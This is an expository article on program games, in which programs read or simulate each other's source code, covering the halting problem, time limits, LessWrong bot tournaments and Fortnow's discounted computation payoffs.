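# Costly computation and time limits when programs inspect each other in games

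## Why having a program's code is not the same as knowing what it will do

A program game is a game in which each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other program's source code as input and outputs an action, and the two actions together determine each player's payoff. The model fits software agents, smart contracts, and institutions that publish the rules they follow. Each player can see all of the other program's code but still has to work out what it will do. That takes time, and the work may never finish or may take more computation than the answer is worth. The player then acts only partly informed.

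The usual test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each decide, without seeing the other's decision, whether to cooperate or defect. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, uses these payoffs, with player 1's listed first:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Player 1 defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

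Defecting earns a player one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does (4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects). Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone. Both players would prefer mutual cooperation, which gives each of them 3 points instead of 1.

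Players have more options when they submit programs instead of choosing actions directly. Program p₁ takes the text of p₂ as input and outputs the action p₁(p₂), and p₂ likewise outputs p₂(p₁). Player 1 then earns u₁(p₁(p₂), p₂(p₁)), where u₁ is player 1's entry in the table, and player 2 earns the corresponding u₂. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player gains by submitting a different program. Tennenholtz (2004) gave this definition in *Program Equilibrium*, building on John von Neumann's 1945 observation that a program is both a list of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

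### Cooperation by comparing texts

The simplest programs ignore their input. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls the program that always cooperates CooperateBot and the one that always defects DefectBot. The paper also names CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects.

If both players submit CliqueBot, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player earns 3. If player 2 submits any other program, the texts differ and player 1's CliqueBot defects, so player 2 earns 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating. Neither player gains by switching, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of a game played only once.

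CliqueBot gets this result by comparing its own text with the other program's, character by character, until it finds a difference or reaches the end. This requires no prediction. CliqueBot never runs the other program, so nothing in that program can slow it down. Either the game supplies CliqueBot's text, or CliqueBot reconstructs it by a standard trick called quining. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, spelled out the trick in English and in BASIC. The program stores a quotation of its own instructions, then checks that the other text consists of those instructions followed by the same quotation.

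Howard took the setting from Ken Binmore, who in the 1980s suggested studying players with their Gödel numbers (whole numbers that encode a program's text) written on their foreheads. Binmore still thought cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma was irrational. Howard wanted to make precise the argument, discussed by Anatol Rapoport in 1966, that two equally rational players in the same position must reach the same decision and so had better cooperate. Just before his paper went to print, Howard discovered that R. Preston McAfee had reached the same result in an unpublished 1984 article.

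Ariel Rubinstein, in his 1998 book *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, extended the idea to other games and outcomes, as Tennenholtz did later. Results of this kind are known as folk theorems. Tennenholtz's version covers every combination of payoffs that the players can reach by randomising their actions independently and that gives each player at least the minimax payoff. This is the lowest payoff to which the opponent can hold a player who responds as well as possible. In the table above it is 1, because a player whose opponent is certain to defect can still get 1 by defecting. The proof uses a longer CliqueBot. Both players submit the same program, which lists an agreed action and a punishment for each player. The program carries out the agreed action if the two submitted texts match and the punishment if they do not.

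The agreed outcome need not be fair. If player 1 cooperates half the time and player 2 always does, player 1 earns 3.5 on average and player 2 earns 1.5. Since 1.5 is more than 1, player 2 would still do worse by submitting any other program, so this uneven split is also a program equilibrium.

All of these equilibria are fragile. Howard noticed that adding a few spaces to one line leaves a program's behavior unchanged but makes it fail the comparison. Two CliqueBots that differ in this way defect against each other and earn 1 each, although their programmers had the same intention. A program can be given a list of acceptable texts, but Barasz and colleagues object that somebody then has to do all the relevant reasoning beforehand, outside the program. Howard also considered comparing only the subroutine that handles the Prisoner's Dilemma, which lets otherwise different programs cooperate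 if that subroutine matches character for character.

### Running the other program, or proving something about it

Inspection here means any use of the opponent's code to predict its action. Comparing texts takes the least computation and provides the least information. It can identify a copy, but it shows almost nothing about any other opponent. CliqueBot therefore gives the same treatment to CooperateBot, DefectBot and a version of itself that differs only in spelling.

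Simulation means running the opponent's program to see what it outputs. It produces the same result for any two programs that act alike, even if their code differs. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that it also works on programs too opaque to analyse, such as large neural networks. However, a simulation takes at least roughly as long as the program it runs, and the opponent's author decides how long that program takes.

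A program can also look for a proof that its opponent will cooperate. A proof can establish what a program does without executing every step, and it can sometimes establish that a loop never ends, which running the program cannot do. But Cooper and colleagues note that such a proof may be difficult or impossible to find for a large neural network. The search also needs a limit, because no general procedure decides whether a statement has a proof. Oesterheld remarks that without a limit on proof length, a program that cooperates if a proof exists and defects if none does is not a computer program in the usual sense.

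One way to make such reasoning easier is to let players submit only very simple programs. In *Program equilibrium*, van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011) replaced programs with finite decision trees whose branches carry conditions on the other players' behaviour. These strategies always halt, but they found that deciding whether a set of them has any consistent outcome is still NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in all cases.

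### Two programs that run each other

A FairBot is a program that cooperates if it finds that the opponent cooperates with it. The obvious two-line version runs the opponent's program on FairBot's own code and returns its output. This simulating FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot.

Suppose two simulating FairBots, A and B, play each other. To choose its action, A starts running B on A's text. B starts by running A on B's text, and that inner copy of A starts by running another copy of B. Each layer waits for the one below it, so no layer ever outputs an action. Howard described this regress in 1988, right after remarking that writing a program that forecasts its opponent looks easy at first glance.

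Even when two programs are short and each player can read both, the code may not determine what they will do. If each program copies the other's action, both cooperating and both defecting are consistent with the code. If one program copies its opponent and the other does the opposite of its opponent, no pair of actions works. Adding a rule that breaks this circularity changes the programs. Later work on program games consists largely of such rules, including simulations that stop at random.

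### Why no program can settle every case

It would help if a program could check in advance whether running its opponent will ever produce an action. This is trivial for some opponents, but no check can work for all of them. That follows from a classic result of computability theory, the undecidability of the halting problem.

No checker can take any program with its input, always stop, and always return the correct answer about whether that program halts. If such a checker existed, anybody could write a program that applies the checker to itself and does the opposite of the answer. This program would loop forever if the checker returned "halts" and stop at once if it returned "runs forever", so the checker would be wrong either way.

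The same construction defeats predictions of actions, even among programs that always halt. If player 1's program contains a predictor, player 2's program can copy it, apply it to itself, and output the action it does not predict. The prediction is then false, even though player 2's program halts and player 1 can read its code. Player 2's program needs slightly more running time than the predictor it contains, so a predictor with enough extra time can be right about every opponent that has to finish sooner.

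Anderlini (1990), in *Some Notes on Church's Thesis and the Theory of Games*, proved that when Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, play games against each other, no machine always plays the correct strategy given its opponent's choice. The difficulty arises in games where the best reply depends on what the opponent does, unlike the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting is the best reply to either action. Canning (1992), in *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium*, showed that computable rational play is possible, and leads to a Nash equilibrium, if the players face only a suitable class of solvable games and only opponents who use rational algorithms themselves.

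These results also rule out the natural fix for CliqueBot, which is to make it cooperate with any program that behaves as it does, not just those with the same text. Van der Hoek and colleagues point out that no procedure can decide in general whether two programs behave alike.

Undecidability is a limit on methods that must work on every program. If the opponent's program halts, a reader can learn this by running it. But if it has produced no output after a million steps, it may choose an action at the next step or never.

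### What the rules do with a program that never halts

A program that does not halt on the input it receives never outputs an action, so the payoff table has no entry for it. The game therefore needs a rule for what happens in that case.

Tennenholtz rules out programs that never halt by forbidding loops. Programs in his language can assign values, compare texts and branch, and every branch ends in an action. If a program breaks the rules, its author gets a lower payoff than any in the game's table, and all other players get a higher one than any in the table. This language is enough for the folk theorem, which needs only text comparison, but it cannot express the simulating FairBot or any open-ended search. A game can instead assign a default action, such as defection in Oesterheld's example, to any program that fails to produce one. It can also set a payoff for not halting, as *Program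 Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow 2008) does by giving a payoff of zero to a program that never halts. Cooper and colleagues leave the outcome undefined and restrict the programs that players may submit, so that nobody can refuse to halt for strategic reasons.

The choice can decide who cooperates. Take two simulating FairBots, which never halt against each other, and change nothing except the ruling:

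| Ruling on nonhalting | Payoffs | Program equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Loops forbidden | none | The players cannot submit these programs |
| Default action: defect | 1, 1 | No, switching to CooperateBot earns 3 |
| Default action: cooperate | 3, 3 | Yes |
| Payoff of zero for not halting | 0, 0 | No, switching to CooperateBot earns 3 |

If the default is cooperation, a player who switches to a defecting program earns 1 instead of 3, because the opposing FairBot detects the defection and defects too. A player who switches to another nonhalting program gets the default and still earns 3.

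A careless rule about programs that never halt also lets a player use looping as a threat. Suppose both players earn 0 whenever either program runs forever. Player 1 could then submit a program that defects if the opponent is CooperateBot and loops forever otherwise. Player 2 earns 0 whatever they submit, so CooperateBot is a best reply, and if player 2 submits it, player 1 earns 4. This is a program equilibrium, yet player 2 gets less than the minimax payoff of 1, which cannot happen in equilibrium when every program must halt. Fortnow's rule removes the threat because it gives the zero to the player whose program loops, not to the opponent.

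A referee applying the rule "defect if the program never halts" must first determine whether the program halts, and no general method can do this because the halting problem is undecidable. The rule still works as a definition in a theorem, but an actual tournament has to cut programs off after some number of seconds or steps, so Howard wrote such a limit into his rules. Under such a limit, a program that would halt after the cutoff is treated the same as one that never halts.

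### Three reasons for not knowing

Inspection is partial when the opponent's code is fully visible but its action remains uncertain. The remedy depends on why the uncertainty remains.

Sometimes the answer cannot be computed. Two FairBots that simulate each other never choose an action, however long they run, and no general test can identify all such cases in advance. A faster computer does not help, but different programs or a different ruling may.

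In other cases an answer exists, but the program runs out of budget before finding it. The budget is the maximum number of steps, seconds or proof characters that a program may use for inspection. Howard imagined programs that simulate an opponent for N steps, defect if it has not halted by then, and otherwise copy the action the simulation produces. A larger N makes more opponents predictable, but no program is better than all others, because for any N somebody can write an opponent that takes longer to halt. When a slow program faces a fast one of this type, the fast one will copy its action, so the slow program's author is choosing between a payoff of 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting.

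Finally, a player may be able to work out what a program will do but decide that the answer isn't worth the cost. If inspection turns mutual defection into mutual cooperation, it raises the player's payoff from 1 to 3, so an inspection that costs more than 2 leaves the player worse off even when it succeeds. The opponent also influences this cost by choosing how hard its program is to read.

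## A fixed time limit: tournaments of programs that run each other

Howard's program that simulates its opponent for a limited number of steps always produces an action, but sometimes the simulation reaches the limit before producing the opponent's action. The program's author has to decide in advance what it will do in that case.

### How a budget sorts opponents

We can call a program of this kind with a budget of T steps a timed FairBot. It copies the opponent's action if one appears within T steps, and otherwise plays a default action that its author chose.

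Within the budget of T steps, an opponent cooperates, defects, or remains undecided, meaning it has produced no output when the budget runs out.

A defector can deliberately enter the undecided class by counting to T before it acts. This does not reduce its author's payoff unless the game penalizes running time, as it does with Fortnow's discounted payoffs, which shrink with every step. Raising T does not prevent this, even if the game stops every program after L steps. A simulator must reserve some of its L steps for its own answer, and each simulated step usually takes several real ones, so an opponent that uses nearly all of its L steps always stays undecided.

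The default therefore matters a great deal. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs from the previous section, and timed FairBot's payoff listed first, the results are:

| Opponent | Default: defect | Default: cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates within T steps | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Defects within T steps | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Cooperates too late | 4, 0 | 3, 3 |
| Defects too late | 1, 1 | 0, 4 |
| Identical timed FairBot | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

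Defecting by default keeps defectors from gaining by running slowly, but it also punishes programs that are slow for other reasons. Against any slow opponent whose action does not depend on the default, defecting earns one point more than cooperating, as it always does in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Against an identical copy, cooperating by default earns two points more, so it is the better choice only if the author expects more than one copy for every two other slow opponents.

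Two identical timed FairBots are not a program equilibrium under either default. If both default to defecting, a player who switches to CooperateBot earns 3 instead of 1. If both default to cooperating, a player who switches to a slow defector earns 4 instead of 3. The earlier equilibrium between FairBots without a time limit depended on a referee who could tell a slow program from an endless one, and on FairBots that always waited long enough to detect a defection. A real time limit removes both conditions. Programs that search for proofs must also choose whether to cooperate or defect when their search fails.

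### When the opponent has a budget too

Suppose two timed FairBots have equal budgets. Each starts by running the other, and the simulated copy starts a simulation of its own. That copy cannot reach its default until it has used up its budget, and by then the outer program has used up its own, so both FairBots time out and play their defaults.

Now suppose program A has a budget of 1,000 steps and program B has 10,000. A simulates B, but B outputs nothing until its own simulation of A finishes, which takes more than 1,000 steps, so A times out and plays its default action. B simulates A's 1,000 steps, reaches the default action, and copies it. If each simulated step takes five real steps, B needs about 5,000 steps, well within its budget. With a budget of 2,000 steps, B would time out too. A larger budget helps only if it covers the smaller one plus the overhead of simulating it.

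The weaker computer in effect moves first, because A's action is settled before B chooses and B learns what it is. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this helps A's author only if B is sure to copy A's action. The author can then make cooperation the default and earn 3. But A cannot simulate B within its budget to check whether B copies or defects, and B's author would earn 4 by submitting a slow defector instead.

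The order of moves matters more in Chicken, a game in which two drivers head toward each other and each decides whether to swerve or go straight. These payoffs are typical, with player 1's listed first:

| | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Player 1 goes straight | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each driver wants to do the opposite of the other, so copying the opponent makes little sense here. Suppose both programs instead play the best reply to the action their simulation produces, going straight against a driver who swerves and swerving against one who goes straight. A still times out and B still finds A's default. If that default is straight, B swerves, so A earns 4 and B earns 1. B has ten times A's budget but gets the worse result, because all it learns from the extra computation is that it should swerve.

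A's advantage depends on its default. If A swerved by default, B would go straight and the payoffs would be reversed. B's player can also regain the advantage by submitting a program that goes straight without looking at its opponent. A can detect this within its 1,000 steps, and it swerves. The strongest position is therefore a budget of zero, and both players can choose it. If one program goes straight without looking and the other looks first, they earn 4 and 1, respectively. If neither looks, they crash and earn 0 each. If both look with equal budgets and swerve by default, they earn 3 each. These are the payoffs of Chicken again, and each player now wants to be the one whose program doesn't look while the other's does.

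Gilboa and Samet (1989) found a related advantage in repeated games in *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality*. The stronger player can use any strategy, but the weaker player must use a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of internal states that picks each action based on its current state and changes state as play goes on. The automaton must also be connected, meaning it can get from any state to any other. This rules out machines that punish the opponent forever for one early move.

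Under these conditions the stronger player has a dominant strategy, one that does at least as well as any other whichever automaton it meets. Roughly, because no experiment does permanent damage, the stronger player can experiment until it knows how the automaton behaves and then play the best reply. But Gilboa and Samet show that in some games the weaker player can "blackmail" the stronger one, because the stronger one is certain to adapt. In repeated Chicken, for example, an automaton with a single state can go straight in every round, and an opponent who has worked this out does best to keep swerving.

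Their stronger player learns from many rounds of play, whereas B learns from a simulation before a game played only once. In both cases the weaker player gains because the stronger one finds out what the weaker one will do and can no longer influence that choice.

Being predictable is a disadvantage in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and one player wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. B would find A's default and win every time. Gilboa and Samet prove the corresponding result for repeated zero-sum games: the stronger player can drive the automaton's long-run payoff down to its maxmin level, the most that the automaton's player can guarantee. The advantage shrinks if the other player is only moderately stronger. Ben-Porath (1993), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, let both players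 use automata and showed that as both machines grow, the value of the repeated zero-sum game approaches the value of the game played once, even if one machine's size is a polynomial (the square, for instance) of the other's.

### Three contests and their clocks

LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, has hosted several contests between programs that can run each other. The organisers of three of them chose different time limits and different rules for programs that exceeded them:

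| | 2011 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the opponent's program | Run it | Read it and run it | Run it |
| Rounds per match | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Time allowed | 0.01 to 0.1 seconds per round | 10 seconds | 5 seconds per round |
| Result of running out of time | Both players get 0 for the round | Worst of both actions for that player | Counts as defection |

Only the 2013 contest was a program game in the full sense. In the other two, a program could run its opponent's code but not read it, which rules out CliqueBot.

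The 2011 organiser kept the exact time allowance secret. A program running inside an opponent's simulation usually has less time than in the real match, so a program that knows the official allowance can tell when it is being simulated and behave well only then. The organiser instead announced a range and let entrants plan for any value within it. Even the shortest time in the range was enough for several dozen one-round simulations of a simple strategy. To prevent endless regress, he required every chain of simulations to end in a strategy that does not simulate other programs. One of his own sample strategies, which did whatever its opponent would do in its place, still crashed when it played itself, as a reader guessed from the description.

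Giving both players 0 for a timeout lets a slow program hurt its opponent. In the 2011 contest mutual defection gave each player 2, so a slow program could push an opponent that insisted on simulating it below 2, though it would lose just as much itself. The 2013 rule was meant to prevent this. A program that failed to return an action got the payoff it would have had by cooperating, while its opponent got the payoff it would have had if the program had defected. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier, a program that times out earns 3 against a cooperator and 0 against a defector, in each case one less than it would by defecting. Its opponent does no better than against a defector. A player who cares only about their own points should therefore not want to time out or to trick an opponent into timing out.

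Before the contest, a participant pointed out a gap in this reasoning. The program with the highest total would win half a bitcoin, then worth about $50, so lowering a rival's score could help an entrant win. A defector earns 1 whether its opponent defects or times out, but the opponent earns 1 for defecting and 0 for timing out. The organiser agreed but expected the effect to be small. He also thought that any program that examined its opponents closely enough to be tricked into timing out was probably looking for a way to cooperate, so tricking it would waste an opportunity.

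### The 2013 tournament

Entrants submitted programs in Scheme, a dialect of the programming language Lisp in which a program can easily run another program it receives as data. Each program played every other program once. In *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (2013), the organiser, Alex Mennen, reported 21 entries and top scores of 39, 38 and 36. The top three programs all ignored the opponent's code and acted at random. The winner, submitted by Margaret Sy, defected 80 per cent of the time, and the other two chose each action with equal probability.

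Random play defeats a simulator for reasons unrelated to speed. When timed FairBot runs a program that flips a coin, it gets the result of one flip, but the program flips again in the match, so cooperation in the simulation doesn't predict the next action. With the earlier payoffs, a program that defects 80 per cent of the time earns 1.4 on average against timed FairBot, while a program that always defects openly earns 1.

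A simulator can detect random opponents by running the opponent several times and defecting if the results differ. An opponent that flips a fair coin gives the same result in all five of five runs only one time in sixteen. But five runs take five times as long as one, so a program that needs to detect both random and slow opponents has to divide its time between the two checks.

A player called Quinn exploited the ten-second limit with a program that cooperated with CooperateBot but, against any other opponent, slept for nine seconds and then defected. An opponent could run it once within the limit but not twice. In the comments on Mennen's report, Quinn explained that anyone who simulated the program twice would probably discover that it was hostile and defect. Quinn reasoned that the program would then earn 1 point either way, so it might as well deprive that opponent of a point. Like other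 slow defectors, the program hides its action, but it is also designed to make an opponent that simulates it run out of time.

Only HonoreDB's program fell into the trap, because it ran its opponents twice without a timer. Quinn may even have lost points as a result, since HonoreDB's program had cooperated with another entry that defected against everyone. The four longest programs all used a separate timer to stop their simulations, and several simulators defected when time ran out. Sleeping gained Quinn nothing against these simulators, which matches the prediction in the first table for programs that defect by default.

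The tournament consisted of a single run, although several programs acted at random. A commenter repeated it 100 times with the same programs, and the ranking changed:

| Entry | Behaviour | Tournament score | Mean of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margaret Sy | Random, 80% defection | 39 | 34.95 |
| rpglover64 | Random, 50% defection | 38 | 32.03 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Random, 50% defection | 36 | 32.48 |
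| selbram | Simulated opponents; always defected in the tournament | 34 | 36.15 |
| BloodyShrimp | Simulated opponents | 34 | 34.37 |
| Quinn | Slow defector | 33 | 37.08 |

Quinn's slow defector came first on average, and the two coin-flippers fell to sixth and seventh place. Luck alone could easily produce differences of this size. Three identical CooperateBots scored 24, 26 and 28 in the tournament, but their averages over the reruns were within 0.06 of each other. The original result is therefore poor evidence that ignoring the opponent's code beats reading it. It does show why an entrant who only wants to finish first might play at random, since a program whose scores vary widely has a better chance of winning a single run.

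The reruns remove the luck but keep the same opponents, who were unusual. Four of the 21 programs acted at random, three always cooperated, and nobody submitted a plain DefectBot. One player who submitted CooperateBot had first simulated many of the strategies discussed before the contest. Always cooperating did fairly well in those simulations, because many of the strategies tested whether an opponent cooperated with CooperateBot. Another player who submitted CooperateBot had noticed that the discussion was mostly about enforcing cooperation rather than exploiting weak programs. The player selbram had expected many more programs that simulate and copy each other. His program was meant to cooperate with these, but it met so few that it defected throughout.

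Programming skill also affected the results. One of the most elaborate entries crashed whenever it simulated a program that ran other code, because its author had misunderstood how Scheme would execute it. Some entrants chose simple strategies because they did not know Scheme. The high average scores of defectors may therefore reflect the shortage of competent conditional cooperators more than the value of simulation.

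### The 2014 tournament

The next organiser used Haskell, which let him restrict what the programs could do. Each of the 11 entries played 100-round matches against all the others. The organiser then eliminated the lower-scoring half and had the rest play again, until one program remained or the survivors tied. He repeated the whole tournament 1,000 times. In each round, two cooperators got 3 points each, two defectors got 1 each, and a lone defector got 5 while the cooperator got 0.

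A program could run its opponent from any point in a match and against any third program, so it could simulate what the opponent would do in round 100 after 99 rounds of cooperation. This matters because all players knew how long the match would last. Defecting in the last round is safe because nobody can punish it afterward. If both players expect defection in round 100, they have no reason to cooperate in round 99 either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round 1.

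Simulation lets a program punish a defection before it happens. After the tournament, a participant gave a simple example of a program that defects if anyone has defected before. In round 98 it simulates the two remaining rounds and defects if the opponent would defect in either of them, or if the simulation times out. Otherwise it cooperates. An opponent that would defect at the end faces defection in the last three rounds. An opponent that defects in round 98 gains 2 points in that round but loses 2 in each of the next two.

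Two such programs can simulate each other without an endless regress. In round 98, each simulates only rounds 99 and 100, and in those rounds neither program simulates anything. The simulations cover only later rounds of a match with a fixed length, so they eventually stop, whereas the one-round game has no such stopping point.

In rough terms, the strongest entries checked whether the opponent would punish defection, cooperated if it would, and defected if it would not. CheeseBot, DavidMonRoBot and VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot tied for first place in 963 of the 1,000 tournaments. CheeseBot and DavidMonRoBot also shared first place in five others. TatForTit won the remaining 32, and it won whenever it survived the first stage and VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot did not.

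TatForTit won those tournaments by defecting slightly before its opponents did. Against CheeseBot it defected in round 98 and won the match 298 to 293. Steady cooperation would have given both programs 300, so TatForTit gave up 2 points to lower its rival's score by 7. Like Quinn's sleep, this makes sense only for a player who cares about rank. The presence of a single other program decided whether the tactic won the tournament or failed.

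Two entries used time limits to detect whether their opponents were simulating. TwoFacedTit ran its opponent against MirrorBot, a sample program that simulates whoever it meets. If the opponent also simulated without a limit, the two would run each other endlessly, so when the run took more than ten milliseconds, TwoFacedTit treated the opponent as a simulator and cooperated with it. Against faster opponents, it played tit-for-tat, repeating the opponent's previous action, until the last round, when it defected. DavidMonRoBot ran its opponent against a program designed to time out. If the opponent still answered promptly, it was not simulating, and DavidMonRoBot looked for ways to exploit it. Against simulators, DavidMonRoBot played tit-for-tat.

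These programs treated a slow opponent as one that would notice a defection, whereas the 2013 programs that used timers treated it as probably hostile. Either inference can be right, depending on which programs have entered. DavidMonRoBot also limited its own simulations to a few hundred milliseconds so that opponents could finish simulating it. A program that is going to cooperate benefits from running quickly, because its opponent may defect if the answer comes too late.

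Contests with 11 or 21 volunteers can show that people who write such programs independently come up with slow defectors, timers and tests for simulators, and that defecting by default protects against at least one slow defector. They also expose practical problems that a theorem about budgets leaves out. They are too small to show which strategy is best in general.

### When the clock itself fails

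The most instructive of these problems appeared in the comments before the 2014 tournament, when a participant tested a program called TrollBot. It simulated its opponent for up to ten milliseconds and then did the opposite of the move it predicted, or cooperated if the simulation timed out. TrollBot did better than its author expected, and it beat a sample program called SmarterMirrorBot by 500 points to 0. SmarterMirrorBot also simulated its opponents, so TrollBot's simulation should have timed out and both programs should have cooperated.

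Another participant worked out what had happened:

1. TrollBot started a ten-millisecond timer and ran SmarterMirrorBot against MirrorBot.
2. Inside that simulation, SmarterMirrorBot started its own ten-millisecond timer and ran MirrorBot against a second MirrorBot, which led to an endless regress.
3. TrollBot's timer had started earlier, so it went off first. It sent an interrupt that was supposed to stop the whole simulation.
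4. The inner timer's code intercepted every interrupt, including this one. It reported to SmarterMirrorBot that its simulation had timed out.
5. SmarterMirrorBot carried on and chose to cooperate. TrollBot received this answer as if it had arrived on time, and defected.

The outer program had set a time limit, but the program inside it could intercept the signal that time had run out. The participant suggested a fix but warned that the outcome could still depend on which of two nearly simultaneous events the computer handled first.

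Timing errors also affected a few of the 1,000 tournaments. TwoFacedTit used no randomness and normally cooperated with VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot until late in the match. In one tournament it defected in round 50, and in another VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot defected against it in round 43. Both times the two programs then defected for the rest of the match, and different programs reached the next stage. The participant who found these cases suspected that the computer had briefly run slower than usual. If so, the time limit in seconds had made deterministic programs slightly unpredictable, even to an opponent that had simulated them correctly.

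Counting steps instead of seconds avoids this. Before the 2011 contest, forum members discussed a tournament that would give each program 10,000 instructions per round, and one of them wrote a small version of Scheme for the purpose. A program could run another program for a fixed number of instructions and get back either a result or a message that the instructions had run out. The same run always ended the same way. The inner program could not suppress the message or look up how many instructions it had left, and not knowing the number made it harder for it to tell that it was being simulated.

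Even when the limit is counted in steps, a program may be unable to simulate a slow opponent in time. In the same discussion, another member proposed submitting an ordinary tit-for-tat program that would defect in the last three rounds, padded with extra work to use exactly 10,000 instructions. An opponent with the same limit could not have run it to the end and still had an instruction left to act on the result.

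## Payoffs that shrink with every step of computation

Under a fixed time limit, a program keeps its full payoff if it finishes by the last permitted step and loses all of it if it runs one step longer. In the blog post *Discounted Time* (2008), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow objected that people do not value time this way. Someone who is happy to have a problem solved in an hour is not miserable if it takes 61 minutes. He borrowed a rule from economics, where people value a dollar next year slightly less than a dollar today. Applied to computation, the rule reduces the value of the answer by the same tiny fraction with each step.

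Later that year, Fortnow applied this penalty to program games. He could then drop Tennenholtz's ban on loops, because a player whose program runs forever loses the whole payoff.

### What a step costs

Programs must be deterministic, although a player may choose at random which one to submit. If player 1's program outputs an action after t₁ steps, player 1 earns

δ^t₁ × u₁(a₁, a₂),

where a₁ and a₂ are the two actions and δ (delta) is a number slightly below 1. Player 2's payoff shrinks in the same way with t₂. Fortnow suggested δ = 1 − 10⁻¹² for the computers of the time, so each step costs one trillionth of the payoff:

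| Steps used | Share of the payoff kept | What is left of a payoff of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 99.9999% | 2.999997 |
| 1 billion | 99.9% | 2.997 |
| 100 billion | 90.5% | 2.71 |
| 1 trillion | 36.8% | 1.10 |
| 10 trillion | 0.005% | 0.0001 |

A billion steps reduce the payoff by about 0.1 per cent, so comparing two texts or running a short program barely lowers it. If reading the opponent's code turns mutual defection into mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a program gains by doing so as long as 3δ^t is greater than 1. This allows about 1.1 trillion steps, or 18 minutes on a machine that executes a billion steps per second.

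Steps already taken don't affect whether a program should continue. If another r steps would raise the undiscounted payoff from x to y, continuing is better than stopping whenever δ^r × y is greater than x.

The opponent can make itself slower to read by delaying its action. Suppose it counts for 200 billion steps before it acts, and a simulator needs five real steps for each step it simulates. The opponent keeps 82 per cent of its payoff, while the simulator needs a trillion steps and keeps only 37 per cent.

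### Four payoff rules

A program that outputs something other than a permitted action counts as one that never halts. Fortnow's rules cover all four combinations:

| Program 1 | Program 2 | Player 1 earns | Player 2 earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halts | Halts | δ^t₁ × the payoff in the table | δ^t₂ × the payoff in the table |
| Halts | Never halts | δ^t₁ × the highest payoff its action can earn | 0 |
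| Never halts | Halts | 0 | δ^t₂ × the highest payoff its action can earn |
| Never halts | Never halts | 0 | 0 |

A player whose opponent never halts earns the highest payoff for the chosen action, discounted only by the time the player's own program took. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that is almost 3 for a cooperator and almost 4 for a defector. Fortnow chose these rules so that neither player would suffer because the other's program ran for a long time or forever. He noted that his results would also hold if both running times counted, or if a player whose opponent never halts earned the lowest payoff for the chosen action.

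These rules make it less important for a referee to distinguish slow programs from ones that never halt. After 100 trillion steps, a program's own payoff is practically zero even if it eventually halts. Its opponent's payoff can still depend on whether it halts. An opponent that cooperates earns 3 if the program never halts and 0 if the program defects on the next step.

Other models avoid the problem of programs that never halt by restricting which programs players can submit. For example, *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) assumes a set of programs in which each one halts on every other. Fortnow's model allows programs that may not halt, but reduces players' payoffs the longer the programs run.

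Discounting discourages long computation only if no payoff is negative. Multiplying a loss by δ makes it smaller, so a player facing a loss would want to delay, and a program that never halts would avoid the loss altogether. The level of the payoffs therefore matters, which it usually does not in game theory. Subtracting 5 from every number in the Prisoner's Dilemma table changes nothing in the ordinary game, but in Fortnow's version it would make looping forever better than any outcome in the table.

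### How two programs can share a coin toss

Fortnow's folk theorem covers outcomes that players cannot reach by randomising independently. In Chicken with the payoffs used earlier, for example, the two drivers might want one fair coin to decide who goes straight and who swerves. Each would then earn 2.5 on average, and they would never crash. If each driver tossed a separate coin, they would crash a quarter of the time.

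The theorem requires that each player get at least the pure minimax payoff. To find player 1's, suppose that player 2 picks a single action without randomising and player 1 replies as well as possible. The pure minimax payoff is the lowest payoff to which player 2 can hold player 1 in this way:

m₁ = min over a₂ of max over a₁ of u₁(a₁, a₂).

Player 2's payoff m₂ is defined the same way, with the players exchanged. (The working paper swaps u₁ and u₂ in the two formulas, but its proof requires the definition given here.) In Chicken, m₁ is 1 because a driver whose opponent is certain to go straight can still swerve.

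To share a coin toss, each player first picks a 0 or a 1 at random and writes it into the program. Apart from this digit and the reversal of roles, the two programs contain the same instructions. Player 1's program does the following:

1. It checks whether player 2's program has the agreed text, allowing either digit.
2. If it does, the program reads player 2's digit and compares it with its own. If the digits are equal, player 1 goes straight and player 2 swerves. If they differ, the roles are reversed.
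3. If player 2's program has any other text, player 1's program runs it until it outputs an action, then chooses the reply that gives player 2 the lowest payoff.

Both programs see the same two digits, so they agree on who goes straight. Neither player can rig the result, because the digits are equally likely to match or differ as long as one player picks at random. Longer strings, of n digits each, can produce any set of probabilities that are multiples of 1/2ⁿ. Fortnow credits Ehud Kalai and colleagues with similar techniques for correlating play between commitment devices.

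If both players submit the agreed programs, each earns slightly less than 2.5 because the comparison takes time. This loss approaches zero as δ approaches 1.

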